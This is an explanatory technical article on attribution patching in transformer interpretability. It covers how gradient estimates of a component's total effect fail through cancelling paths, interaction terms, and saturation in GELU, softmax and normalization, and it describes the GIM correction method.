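# Errors in gradient estimates of a transformer component's total effect

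## What is being estimated, and the gradient shortcut

Attribution patching is a mechanistic interpretability method for estimating how much each component of a language model, from an attention head down to a single neuron, contributes to a behaviour, such as answering "Spain" when the text before it names Barcelona and asks for a country. The direct way to measure a component's effect is to change its value, rerun the rest of the model and see how much the output changes. Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a calculation from gradients, which takes far less computation and often gives nearly the same result. But a component can matter a good deal while its estimated effect is close to zero. This can happen when the component affects the output along several routes, raising the score along some and lowering it along others by almost as much. The true effect is then a small difference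 between large quantities, and a modest error in one of them can make that difference disappear from the estimate.

### The residual stream and the paths through it

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds its output. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

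Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the position where it writes its output, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives one number per position. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, applies a linear map to the average and adds the result to the stream.

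An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum z of the stream's entries, applies a non-linear function to z, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, to the stream. In many models the non-linear function is GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU leaves a large positive z almost unchanged and maps a large negative z to near zero, with a smooth transition in between. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream at the final position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

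Suppose the output of a head in a middle layer changes at the final position. The change stays in the residual stream until the end and so reaches the logits. Every later layer at that position also takes the altered stream as input, so its own output may change too, and that second change also travels onward. A path is the list of later layers that the change passes through before it reaches the output, and this list may be empty. With ten later layers there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths at that position alone, because each layer is either on the path or off it. The empty path carries what mediation analysis calls the direct effect, and the others carry the indirect effect. A component at an earlier token position has no empty path, because the model takes its prediction from the final position and only a later attention head can bring the change there.

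Elhage and colleagues wrote the output of small attention-only models as a sum with one term per path, leaving normalization aside. This sum does not carry over to a full transformer. As a commenter on the forum post *The residual expansion* explained, a non-linear layer applied to a sum of inputs does not return the sum of its outputs for each input. The separate paths therefore do not add up to the model's output, even though the residual stream is still the sum of what the components wrote to it. Gradients do add up exactly over paths, by the chain rule, so an estimate built from gradients treats the paths as separate contributions even though they may interact in the real model.

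### Activation patching

Measuring the effect of a component takes two prompts: a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a similar contrast prompt that supplies a replacement value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a study from Google DeepMind that tested attribution patching against exact measurements, use this pair among others:

- clean prompt: "City: Barcelona", then on a new line "Country:", with "Spain" as the target
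- contrast prompt: "City: Beijing", then on a new line "Country:", where the answer would be "China"

Each place name is a single token so that the two prompts line up position by position. The output score S is the negative log probability of "Spain", so it rises as the model becomes less likely to give that answer.

To patch a component n, a researcher first runs the contrast prompt and stores the component's activation, a′. The clean prompt, run in the ordinary way, gives the component a different activation, a. The researcher then runs the clean prompt once more, puts a′ in place of a when the computation reaches n, and lets every later layer recompute. Writing S(a) for the score of the clean run as a function of the value at n, the total effect is

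I(n) = S(a′) − S(a),

the score with n patched minus the clean score. To take invented numbers: if the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.6 after the patch, the score goes from 0.11 to 0.51 and I(n) is about 0.41.

The choice of prompts determines what I(n) measures. Both prompts ask for a country in the same format, so components that recognise the format have nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching them has almost no effect. I(n) therefore mainly measures effects that depend on which city the prompt names. A transformer of this kind computes each position only from itself and earlier positions, so components at positions before the city have exactly the same activation in both runs, and their effect is zero. At positions after the city, the tokens are the same but the activations can differ, because attention heads carry information about the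 city forward.

To measure a component's contribution to behaviour over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average I(n) over the pairs and take the absolute value of the average. Other scores are possible, and a common one is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Kramár and colleagues point out that this difference is linear in the final logits, so it may make a linear estimate look more accurate than the log probability would, since the log probability includes a softmax.

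*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts an activation from the contrast prompt into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into the contrast run. Noising finds components that are necessary for the behaviour, while denoising finds components that are sufficient to restore it. Their results can differ completely. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, noising either one destroys it, but denoising only one has no effect. The definition of I(n) above uses noising, as Kramár and colleagues did in most of their experiments.

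### The first-order estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. The gradient shortcut comes from asking what would happen if the patch were very small. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in activation, and let the patch go in gradually, with a dial t that runs from 0 to 1:

f(t) = S(a + tδ).

At t = 0 this is the clean score and at t = 1 the fully patched score, so I(n) = f(1) − f(0). Taylor's theorem expands the patched score around the clean one:

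f(1) = f(0) + f′(0) + ½f″(0) + …

Keeping only the first derivative gives I(n) ≈ f′(0), and by the chain rule f′(0) is the dot product of δ with the gradient of the score at the clean activation. The estimate is therefore

Î(n) = (a′ − a) · ∇S(a),

contrast activation minus clean activation, times the gradient at the clean activation. For a single neuron this is one multiplication. For a head's output it is a product for each entry of the vector, summed.

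If the score were linear in the activation, the estimate would be exact. Otherwise it omits the second-order term ½f″(0), where f″(0) is the curvature of the score along the direction of the patch, and all higher-order terms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) identifies the curvature term as the dominant error. If f(t) = t², for example, the slope at t = 0 is zero and so is the estimate, yet the full patch raises the score by 1. The estimate misses this increase because the gradient depends only on how the model behaves at and immediately around the clean run.

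The formula is useful because one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, yields ∇S(a) for every component. The pass has to compute the derivative with respect to each intermediate activation anyway as it works back from the score to the input. A researcher runs the clean and contrast prompts forward once each, stores all activations, and runs one backward pass from the clean score. Estimating the effect of any component then takes only subtraction, multiplication and addition.

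| | Activation patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Result | exact total effect | first-order estimate |
| Model runs for N components, one prompt pair | one forward pass per component, so N, besides the runs that supply the stored activations | two forward passes and one backward pass |

The difference is very large for small components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes (each is one neuron at one token position) for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single prompt pair.

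### Nanda's proposal and its expected limits

Neel Nanda presented the method under its present name in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he had worked on at Anthropic. He works in the denoising direction, patching clean activations into the contrast run. He therefore takes the gradient on the contrast run, because in either direction the gradient must be taken on the run that receives the patch. In his example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting a backward pass as two, which makes it 30,000 times faster. He grants that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head across all positions, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

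Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then check with exact patching or stricter tests. He tested it on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Other researchers had already worked out which heads produce this behaviour. The estimates agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but they were bad for the entire residual stream at a position and for the first MLP layer. Nanda could still recover the broad outline of the known circuit from the estimates. One task in one small model is thin evidence, and he wrote that he would have liked much more.

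His predictions about where the method would fail mostly concern the size of the change and the amount of non-linear computation after it. He called them "wild speculations, with some limited empirical backing". He expected trouble with large activations such as the whole residual stream, with early layers whose effects pass through many later ones, with circuits that depend on a few MLP layers, and with attention weights that are very close to zero or one before the patch. In the last case the softmax is saturated, so its slope and the resulting estimate are almost zero, however far the real patch moves the weight. He also warned about answers that depend on two features together, where changing one alone does nothing. Exact patching of one component misses those too. He defended the method in general by arguing that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

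This list of weak spots does not include opposing paths. Nanda did find a related problem in GPT-2 Small, where certain backup heads take over when an earlier head stops contributing. The exact effect of patching the earlier head can be small because the model compensates, while the linear estimate is likely to be large. He considered this somewhat of an advantage because the estimate draws attention to a head that redundancy would otherwise hide. Kramár and colleagues later described the opposite and more harmful error, in which the exact effect is large but the estimate is small because the direct and indirect parts nearly cancel. They identified this cancellation and saturation as two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

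### Why a missed component is worse than a false alarm

Two kinds of error matter when researchers use the estimates to search for components with large effects. A false positive is a component with a large estimate but a small true effect, and a false negative is one with a small estimate but a large true effect. In the procedure of Kramár and colleagues, the researcher ranks all components by the absolute value of the estimate, then patches them one at a time from the top down to measure their exact effects. A false positive near the top wastes one forward pass, after which the researcher knows that its true effect is small. A false negative is far down the ranking, among components that have no real effect. A researcher who patches the top thousand of 2.7 billion components will never reach it, and the only sure way to find it is to patch every component, which the estimates were meant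 to avoid.

Nanda makes the same judgement, and Kramár and colleagues did not measure how common false positives are, reasoning that verification removes them. This holds only if researchers do verify. Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching as a standard tool in automated circuit discovery, where programs take rankings of components as input and researchers cite the resulting circuits as explanations of what the model does. If nobody checks the top-ranked components with exact patching, errors of both kinds end up in the explanation.

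Gradient estimates can also be accurate for most components but have large errors on a few. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A ranking based on these estimates can be nearly right overall and still misplace the few components that a researcher most wanted to find.

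## How mediation analysis divides a total effect

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that studies how a cause produces its effect. The treatment is the cause a researcher changes, and a mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, so its indirect effect is to lower the risk. The two effects have opposite signs, and their balance depends on how likely the women who take the pill are to become pregnant without it.

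Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate direct and indirect effects in medical data. They showed that the usual method, statistical adjustment for the mediator, can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. Even a trial that randomizes the treatment cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Pearl adopted their "pure" direct effect and renamed it "natural" (*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, 2015).

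The mediator can be held fixed in more than one way. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and aspirin also affects the disease. A researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those on the drug with those off it. This measures a controlled direct effect, which may depend on the dose of aspirin. For the natural direct effect, each patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Researchers can't arrange either condition for real patients, because they would need to know how much aspirin the same person would have taken under the other treatment.

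This problem does not arise with a language model, because a researcher can compute the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. With one more run, the researcher can give the mediator its value from one prompt and everything else its value from another.

### Four runs and three effects

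Call every route from the treatment to the outcome that avoids the mediator the bypass. The bypass and the mediator can each be in their treated or untreated state, which makes four possible runs. With invented scores:

| Run | Bypass | Mediator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | untreated | untreated | 0 |
| mediator only | untreated | treated | 1 |
| bypass only | treated | untreated | 2 |
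| both | treated | treated | 2.5 |

The total effect is both − neither = 2.5. It has three parts:

- pure direct effect = bypass only − neither = 2
- pure indirect effect = mediator only − neither = 1
- interaction effect = both − bypass only − mediator only + neither = 2.5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −0.5

The total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction, here 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. This holds for any four scores, because the terms that aren't in the total effect cancel when the three parts are added. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) apply this decomposition to transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

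The interaction of −0.5 means that the mediator contributes less when the bypass is also treated. Changing the mediator raises the score by 1 if the bypass is untreated, but only by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5, if it is treated. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the first change, 1. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the same name for the second, 0.5. With their definition, the pure direct effect and the indirect effect always add up to the total (2 + 0.5), but only because the indirect effect includes the interaction.

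Sometimes the whole effect is interaction. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, this patient recovers only when taking both. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are then zero, although the drug cures the patient.

To see where an interaction comes from, let b be the state of the bypass and m the state of the mediator, and suppose the score is b + m − bm/4. If the treatment moves b from 0 to 2 and m from 0 to 1, this formula gives the four scores in the table. The product term bm/4 makes the effect of each variable depend on the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version for a component of a transformer:

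interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in what the mediator and the bypass add to the residual stream, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, the relevant second derivative is −1/4 everywhere, so the interaction is 1 × (−1/4) × 2 = −0.5.

The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the score is a function of the bypass alone plus a function of the mediator alone. Every linear score is such a sum, so "total = direct + indirect" holds for linear models. The equation is also a better approximation when the changes are small. If b moves only to 1 and m only to 0.5, the pure effects halve but the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, −0.125, which reduces it from 20% of the total effect to 9%.

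### The component as mediator or as treatment

Researchers apply these definitions to activation patching in two ways that give the word "direct" different meanings. For example, a researcher might patch one attention head at the final position, using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing.

In one reading, the prompt is the treatment and the head is a mediator. The researcher asks how changing the city name affects the answer, and the head carries part of that effect. The patch changes the mediator and leaves the bypass unchanged, so it measures an indirect effect. The direct effect is the city name's effect on the output through all paths that avoid this head, including those through other heads. Vig and colleagues and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the terms this way.

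In the other reading, the treatment is the change in the head's activation, the mediators are the later layers, and the prompt stays fixed. The same patch now measures a total effect because every later layer recomputes. Pearl's definitions allow this, since the treatment can be any variable in the model and the mediator can be the set of all variables between it and the outcome. Kramár and colleagues had this reading in mind when they described direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel.

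| | Prompt as treatment | Component as treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | the component | all later layers |
| Direct effect | all routes that avoid the component | the residual stream alone, with later layers fixed |
| Indirect effect | all routes through the component | all routes through at least one later layer |
| Activation patching measures | the indirect effect | the total effect |

Direct and indirect effects can oppose each other in both readings, as with the pill. When the prompt is the treatment, they combine into the effect of changing the whole prompt, which two ordinary runs measure exactly, without attribution patching. When the component is the treatment, they combine into I(n), which attribution patching estimates, so near-cancellation can make its estimate inaccurate only in this reading.

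The direction of patching also matters when the prompt is the treatment. Here the contrast prompt counts as untreated and the clean prompt as treated. In the invented example, denoising starts from the contrast run and raises the score from 0 to 1, so the pure indirect effect is 1. Noising starts from the clean run and lowers the score from 2.5 to 2, so the pure indirect effect plus the interaction is 0.5. If the labels are reversed, the two directions swap roles.

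### A test of additivity in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used the prompt as the treatment and asked which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype ("he") divided by the probability of the stereotypical one ("she"). For this prompt the ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

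The experiments on attention heads used longer prompts from the Winobias dataset, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotypical reading, in which "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the reading in which "she" is the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he". A head's indirect effect is the effect of keeping the original pronoun but giving the head the attention weights it would have had with the other one. The direct effect is the effect of changing the pronoun but keeping the head's original weights. The main results leave out prompts with a negative total effect and the quarter with the smallest positive effects. The average total effect on the remaining prompts was 0.25 in GPT-2 Small and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version.

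The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for the most important single heads and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in such a non-linear model. The sum is exact when the direct and indirect effects do not interact. To test for interaction, they computed each head's indirect effect on each prompt twice, once with the original pronoun and once with the changed one. Without interaction, the two values would be equal. A straight line fitted to the pairs had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two values therefore agreed well on average, but the line left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so some heads must have had noticeable interactions on some prompts.

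Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the choice of prompts. Because the two prompts in a pair differ by a single pronoun, the head and its bypass both change only slightly, which keeps the upper limit on their interaction small. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. When they ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by each version of the indirect effect, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.603 on the gender-bias task, but 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts also differ by one word.

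The scale of the score may also have helped the direct and indirect effects add up to roughly the total effect. Effects that add in the logarithm of a probability ratio multiply in the ratio itself. If two routes each multiply the ratio by 1.12, together they increase it by about 25%, close to the 24% sum of their separate increases. If each multiplies it by 10, together they increase it by 9,900%, while their separate increases sum to 1,800%. The Winobias effects were mostly small enough that this difference mattered little.

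The profession prompts, such as the one about the nurse, had far larger effects, and additivity failed there in a different way. Vig and colleagues changed the model's neurons at the profession word one at a time and added up the indirect effects. In GPT-2 Small the sum was 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap may come from the ratio scale and part from interactions inside the model, but we can't tell how much comes from each using only these two totals.

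### Freezing the later layers

The treatment in these experiments is the prompt, so they do not show whether a component's own direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect. When the component is the treatment, the structure of the residual stream determines whether they do.

Take a component that writes to the stream at the final position, and let r be the final value of the stream there in the clean run. The patch changes what the component writes by a vector d. The later layers respond, and the sum of their outputs at that position changes by a vector m. The fully patched run therefore ends with r + d + m. Let G be everything that happens after the last layer: the final normalization, which rescales the stream according to its size, then the linear map to logits, then the calculation of the score. The four runs have these scores:

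- neither changed: G(r)
- component only, later layers frozen: G(r + d)
- later layers only: G(r + m)
- both: G(r + d + m)

The direct effect is G(r + d) − G(r). To measure it, a researcher patches the component and replaces each later layer's output with its value from the clean run, so the change can reach the output only by staying in the residual stream. To measure the pure indirect effect, G(r + m) − G(r), the researcher keeps the component at its clean value and sets each later layer's output to its value from the patched run. Neither measurement needs another full run, because the clean run gives r, the patched run gives r + d + m, and d is known from the component. The researcher can add or subtract these vectors and apply G.

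All the later layers count as one mediator here, so their non-linear functions affect only the size and direction of m. The direct and indirect routes first combine in G, so any interaction between them must arise there. If the score is a difference between two logits and the final normalization keeps its scale from the clean run, G is linear apart from a constant. The total effect then equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect, however non-linear the later layers are.

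A score based on probability can divide the total effect quite differently from one based on logits. In a simple example that ignores normalization, only two answers have any noticeable probability, and the right answer's logit is 2 above the other's in the clean run. A patch lowers this difference by 3 directly, and the later layers raise it by 2. In logits, the total effect is −3 + 2 = −1, with no interaction. In the negative log probability of the right answer, the direct effect is +1.19, the pure indirect effect is −0.11 and the total is +0.19, which leaves an interaction of −0.89. The later layers reduce the negative log probability only slightly when the right answer is already likely, but much more once the direct effect has made it unlikely. The two routes oppose each other in the same way in both cases, but on the probability scale most of that opposition appears as interaction.

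A gradient estimate of the total effect can be wrong even when the direct and indirect effects add up to it exactly. Whether they add up depends on how d and m combine in G. The gradient estimate also relies on a linear approximation of m as a function of d, and that function can be strongly non-linear.

A component that writes to the residual stream at a position before the final one has no direct path to the score, so patching it with all later layers frozen leaves the score unchanged. Its total effect is therefore entirely indirect, with no interaction term. This applies to components at the Barcelona token, so any cancellation in their effects must occur between different routes through later layers. Key and value vectors are an exception. A head at the final position reads them within their own layer, so patching them can change the score even when all later layers are frozen.

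### Effects along single paths

Pearl also defined the effect along any chosen set of paths, called a path-specific effect. In this definition, each function in the model receives the treated value of an input if the connection from that input is on a chosen path, and the untreated value otherwise. Holding a variable constant is not enough to isolate one path, because the variables on the path have to change.

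Suppose a head A comes before an MLP layer B, which comes before another head C, all at the final position. To measure the effect of A that passes only through B, a researcher runs B on a residual stream containing A's patched output, then combines B's new output with the clean outputs of A and C in the final stream. The pure indirect effect of A is the path-specific effect of all its paths except the empty one, which goes straight from A to the output.

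Researchers who study people cannot measure some path-specific effects with ordinary experiments. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to variables that lie both on the path of interest and on another path to the output. In the example, B lies on the path from A through B and C to the output, but it can also affect the output without going through C. In a transformer, a researcher can still compute the effect by using one value of B's output as the input to C and a different value in the final stream.

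Paths can interact inside a later layer as well as in G, so a full division of the total effect by path needs interaction terms, whose number grows quickly with the number of mediators. For two mediators that do not affect each other, Gao and colleagues divide the total effect into ten parts, six of which are interactions between the treatment and one or both mediators. Treating all later layers as a single mediator avoids this growth but hides any cancellation among them.

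## How GELU, softmax and normalization make the gradient misleading

A gradient estimate replaces every function between the patched component and the score with its tangent line at the clean input. The chain rule multiplies these tangents' slopes along each path. Three functions that lie on most paths through a transformer are curved: the activation function in the MLP layers, the softmax in attention, and the normalization that most models apply to the residual stream before it enters each layer. The error depends on how much each one curves between its clean and patched inputs.

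### GELU

GELU(x) = x·Φ(x) has the derivative

GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + x·φ(x),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a neuron's input is −3 in the clean run and 1 after the patch.

- exact change: GELU(1) − GELU(−3) = 0.841 + 0.004 = 0.845
- gradient estimate: 4 × GELU′(−3) = 4 × (0.0013 − 0.0133) = −0.048

The estimate has the wrong sign and is about 6% of the right size. For very negative inputs, GELU returns a value just below zero that gets closer to zero as the input becomes more negative, so the curve slopes slightly downward at −3. That slope doesn't reflect the steep rise that starts near zero. The neuron is saturated at −3, and because the gradient multiplies the slopes along a path, one saturated function can bring the estimate for the whole path close to zero.

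Adding the second-order term makes this estimate worse. GELU's second derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), which is −0.031 at x = −3. The term adds ½ × (−0.031) × 4² = −0.248, which moves the estimate to −0.296.

The error also depends on which run receives the patch. If the neuron's input goes from 1 to −3 instead, the gradient is taken at x = 1, where the slope is 1.083. The estimated change is then −4.33, about five times the true change of −0.845.

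### Softmax

The dot product of a query with the key at some position gives that position's attention logit, a. If a patch changes only this key, the other logits stay as they are, and their exponentials add up to a constant C. The attention weight on the position is

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − ln C)),

which is a sigmoid function of a. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1.

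If an attention head puts a weight of 0.999 on the city name and a patch lowers that token's logit by 8, the weight falls to 0.251, a change of −0.748. The slope of the softmax at 0.999 is 0.000999, so the gradient estimate is −0.008, about a ninetieth of the true change. For the reverse patch, which raises the weight from 0.251 to 0.999, the estimate is +1.50. This would put the weight at 1.75, above the maximum of 1.

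Heads that attend almost entirely to one position are common and are often the ones researchers want to find. The error affects estimates for queries and keys, because their influence passes through the softmax. It does not arise in the same layer for values, because a head's output is linear in its values once the attention weights are fixed. Kramár and colleagues therefore correct the estimates for queries and keys by recomputing the attention weights exactly.

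### The shared denominator in normalization

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Apart from learned weights and a tiny constant in the denominator, both return a vector with the same norm, whatever the norm of the stream. Both divide every component's contribution to the stream by the same number, which depends on the whole stream, so changing one contribution rescales all the others.

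The gradient is zero along the direction of the stream itself, because making the stream longer or shorter does not change the normalized vector. This matters when a patch replaces a large part of the stream. Suppose a later layer reads the normalized stream along its clean direction, and the reading is 1 in the clean run. If the patch turns the stream by 60° without changing its length, the reading falls to cos 60° = 0.5, but the gradient estimate of this change is zero because the cosine is flat at an angle of zero.

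Several researchers have proposed holding the denominator at its clean value during the backward pass, which turns normalization into a linear function. Two examples show when this helps:

| Change to the stream | Exact change in reading | Gradient estimate | Estimate with fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| turned by 60°, same length | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| halved in length, same direction | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

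The fixed normalization denominator is exact if the patched residual stream has the same norm as the clean one. If the patch changes the norm, the fixed value is wrong, because exact patching recomputes the denominator. Two closely matched prompts probably produce streams with similar norms at most positions, so a fixed denominator suits patching between them better than it suits replacing a component with zero.

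*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for the same rule. When a researcher removes a component, the residual stream usually shrinks, and normalization then amplifies the remaining contributions. This partly compensates for the loss, as Rushing and Nanda had observed, and an ordinary gradient includes that compensation. Fixing the denominator excludes it, so the estimate measures what the component contributed before any compensation. But the compensation is part of the total effect, so this argument supports the rule only for measuring something other than the total effect.

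### Errors of a few per cent

Away from saturation, the same functions produce much smaller errors:

| Function | Clean value | Patched value | Exact change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, by input | −3 | 1 | 0.845 | −0.048 |
| GELU, by input | 1 | 1.5 | 0.558 | 0.542 |
| attention weight | 0.999 | 0.251 | −0.748 | −0.008 |
| attention weight | 0.600 | 0.669 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

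The estimate in the second row is 3% too small, and the one in the last row is 4% too large. Normalization behaves similarly. If a patch turns the stream by only 5°, the gradient estimate is off by about 4% of the size of the change. Zhang and Wang note that GELU and softmax are smooth everywhere and that normalization is smooth unless its input has no variance. Halving a small patch therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

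Slope errors can compound along a path. If a path crosses four functions and the estimate uses a slope 3% too high at each, the estimate for the path is about 13% too high. Errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. For a component with a single path, a 13% error rarely changes its ranking much. But if a second path nearly cancels the first, even a 3% error in one path can be as large as the whole remaining effect, so a false negative can occur even when no function is saturated.

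Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises in the network after the patched neuron. They tried to correct for the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the term ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function, z the neuron's input and δ the change in it. The corrected estimates had errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. Across three model families, the second derivative of the output score was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

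That conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. By the chain rule, the neuron's own share of the curvature is f″(z) times the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The paper's formula omits that slope, which differs from neuron to neuron, so some of the mismatch may come from differences in scale.

### When several positions carry similar values

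Softmax also causes what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair, which is a problem but not an error in the gradient. Attention weights sum to one, so lowering one raises the others. If the other positions carry similar values, the head's output hardly changes.

Let s_k be the attention weight on position k, and let g_k be the derivative of the output score with respect to that weight. Raising the logit a_j raises s_j at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at the rate s_j·s_k. Since 1 − s_j is the sum of the other weights, the derivatives combine into

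∂S/∂a_j = s_j Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over all k ≠ j.

Each term is small if position k has little weight, or if moving weight from j to k would barely change the score. If all the positions with noticeable weight carry equivalent information, every term is small and the gradient nearly vanishes.

Suppose three positions have logits 7, 7 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, and the score is the head's output.

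| Logits | Head's output |
|---|---|
| 7, 7, 0 | 0.9995 |
| 0, 7, 0 | 0.9991 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 |

Lowering either of the first two logits alone changes the output by −0.0005, but lowering both changes it by −0.333. The gradient estimate for each one alone is −0.0016, which is about three times the actual effect but still tiny. So activation patching and its gradient estimate agree here that each effect is small, and both understate how much the two positions matter together. With a saturated softmax, by contrast, the exact effect is large and only the estimate is small.

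To measure how often self-repair happens, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1% of attention weights that mattered most, as measured by g_j·s_j. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and g varied by less than 10% of its mean across those positions. They found cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they plotted, changing the two largest logits together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each separately.

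This confirms that the formula describes real models, although the cases were chosen to fit its assumption. The counts do not show what share of attention is affected. Some of the inputs average more than a thousand tokens, and a single head computes hundreds of thousands of weights for an input of that length.

### GIM: changing the backward pass to estimate joint effects

Edin and colleagues responded with Gradient Interaction Modifications, or GIM. It leaves the model's forward pass alone and changes how the gradient passes backward through three operations:

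1. Run the contrast prompt and the clean prompt, storing the activations and, for the clean prompt, every normalization denominator.
2. Start the backward pass from the clean score. At each attention layer, divide the logits by a temperature of 2, recompute the softmax, and use these flatter weights in the derivative.
3. At each normalization, divide the gradient by the stored denominator and treat that denominator as a constant.
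4. Wherever two activations multiply each other, halve the gradient. This happens where queries meet keys, where attention weights meet values, and in MLP layers that multiply their neurons by a second set of activations called gates.
5. Multiply the resulting gradient by the change in activation, as in ordinary attribution patching.

The higher temperature gives more weight to positions that had almost none. In the example with logits 7, 7 and 0, it raises the third weight from 0.0005 to 0.015. The derivative formula then gives 0.0073 instead of 0.00023, and the estimated effect of lowering both logits of 7 goes from −0.003 to −0.10. The true effect is −0.33. The higher temperature also reduces saturation. For a head with two positions and a weight of 0.999 on one, it raises the slope from 0.001 to 0.030, so the estimated effect of a logit drop of 8 becomes −0.24 instead of −0.008. The true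 effect is −0.748. Edin and colleagues developed this step by trial and error and chose the temperature using one model and two datasets.

They justify the halving with a numerical example. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, then at X = 3 they are 12 and 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero changes the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts X once through the query and once through the key. Halving the estimate gives exactly 180.

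In this example, whether halving improves the estimate depends on the size of the change and on what the researcher patches. If X goes from 3 to 2.9, the product changes by 11.8, the gradient estimate is 12 and the halved estimate is 6. If the researcher patches only the query, the product is linear in what changes, so the gradient estimate is exact and the halved estimate is half the true change. The gradient at a query passes back through two products and the gradient at a value through one, so GIM divides the first by four and the second by two, which can change their ranking. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is too coarse when a component contributes more to the query than to the key, but they found that it improved their results.

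GIM was tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing methods that search for circuits. Each method ranks edges, the connections between pairs of components. The test keeps a given fraction of the top-ranked edges, replaces the activations on all the others with values from the contrast prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. The final score averages this over many fractions. It can exceed 1, because removing edges that lower the logit difference can leave a circuit with a larger logit difference than the full model.

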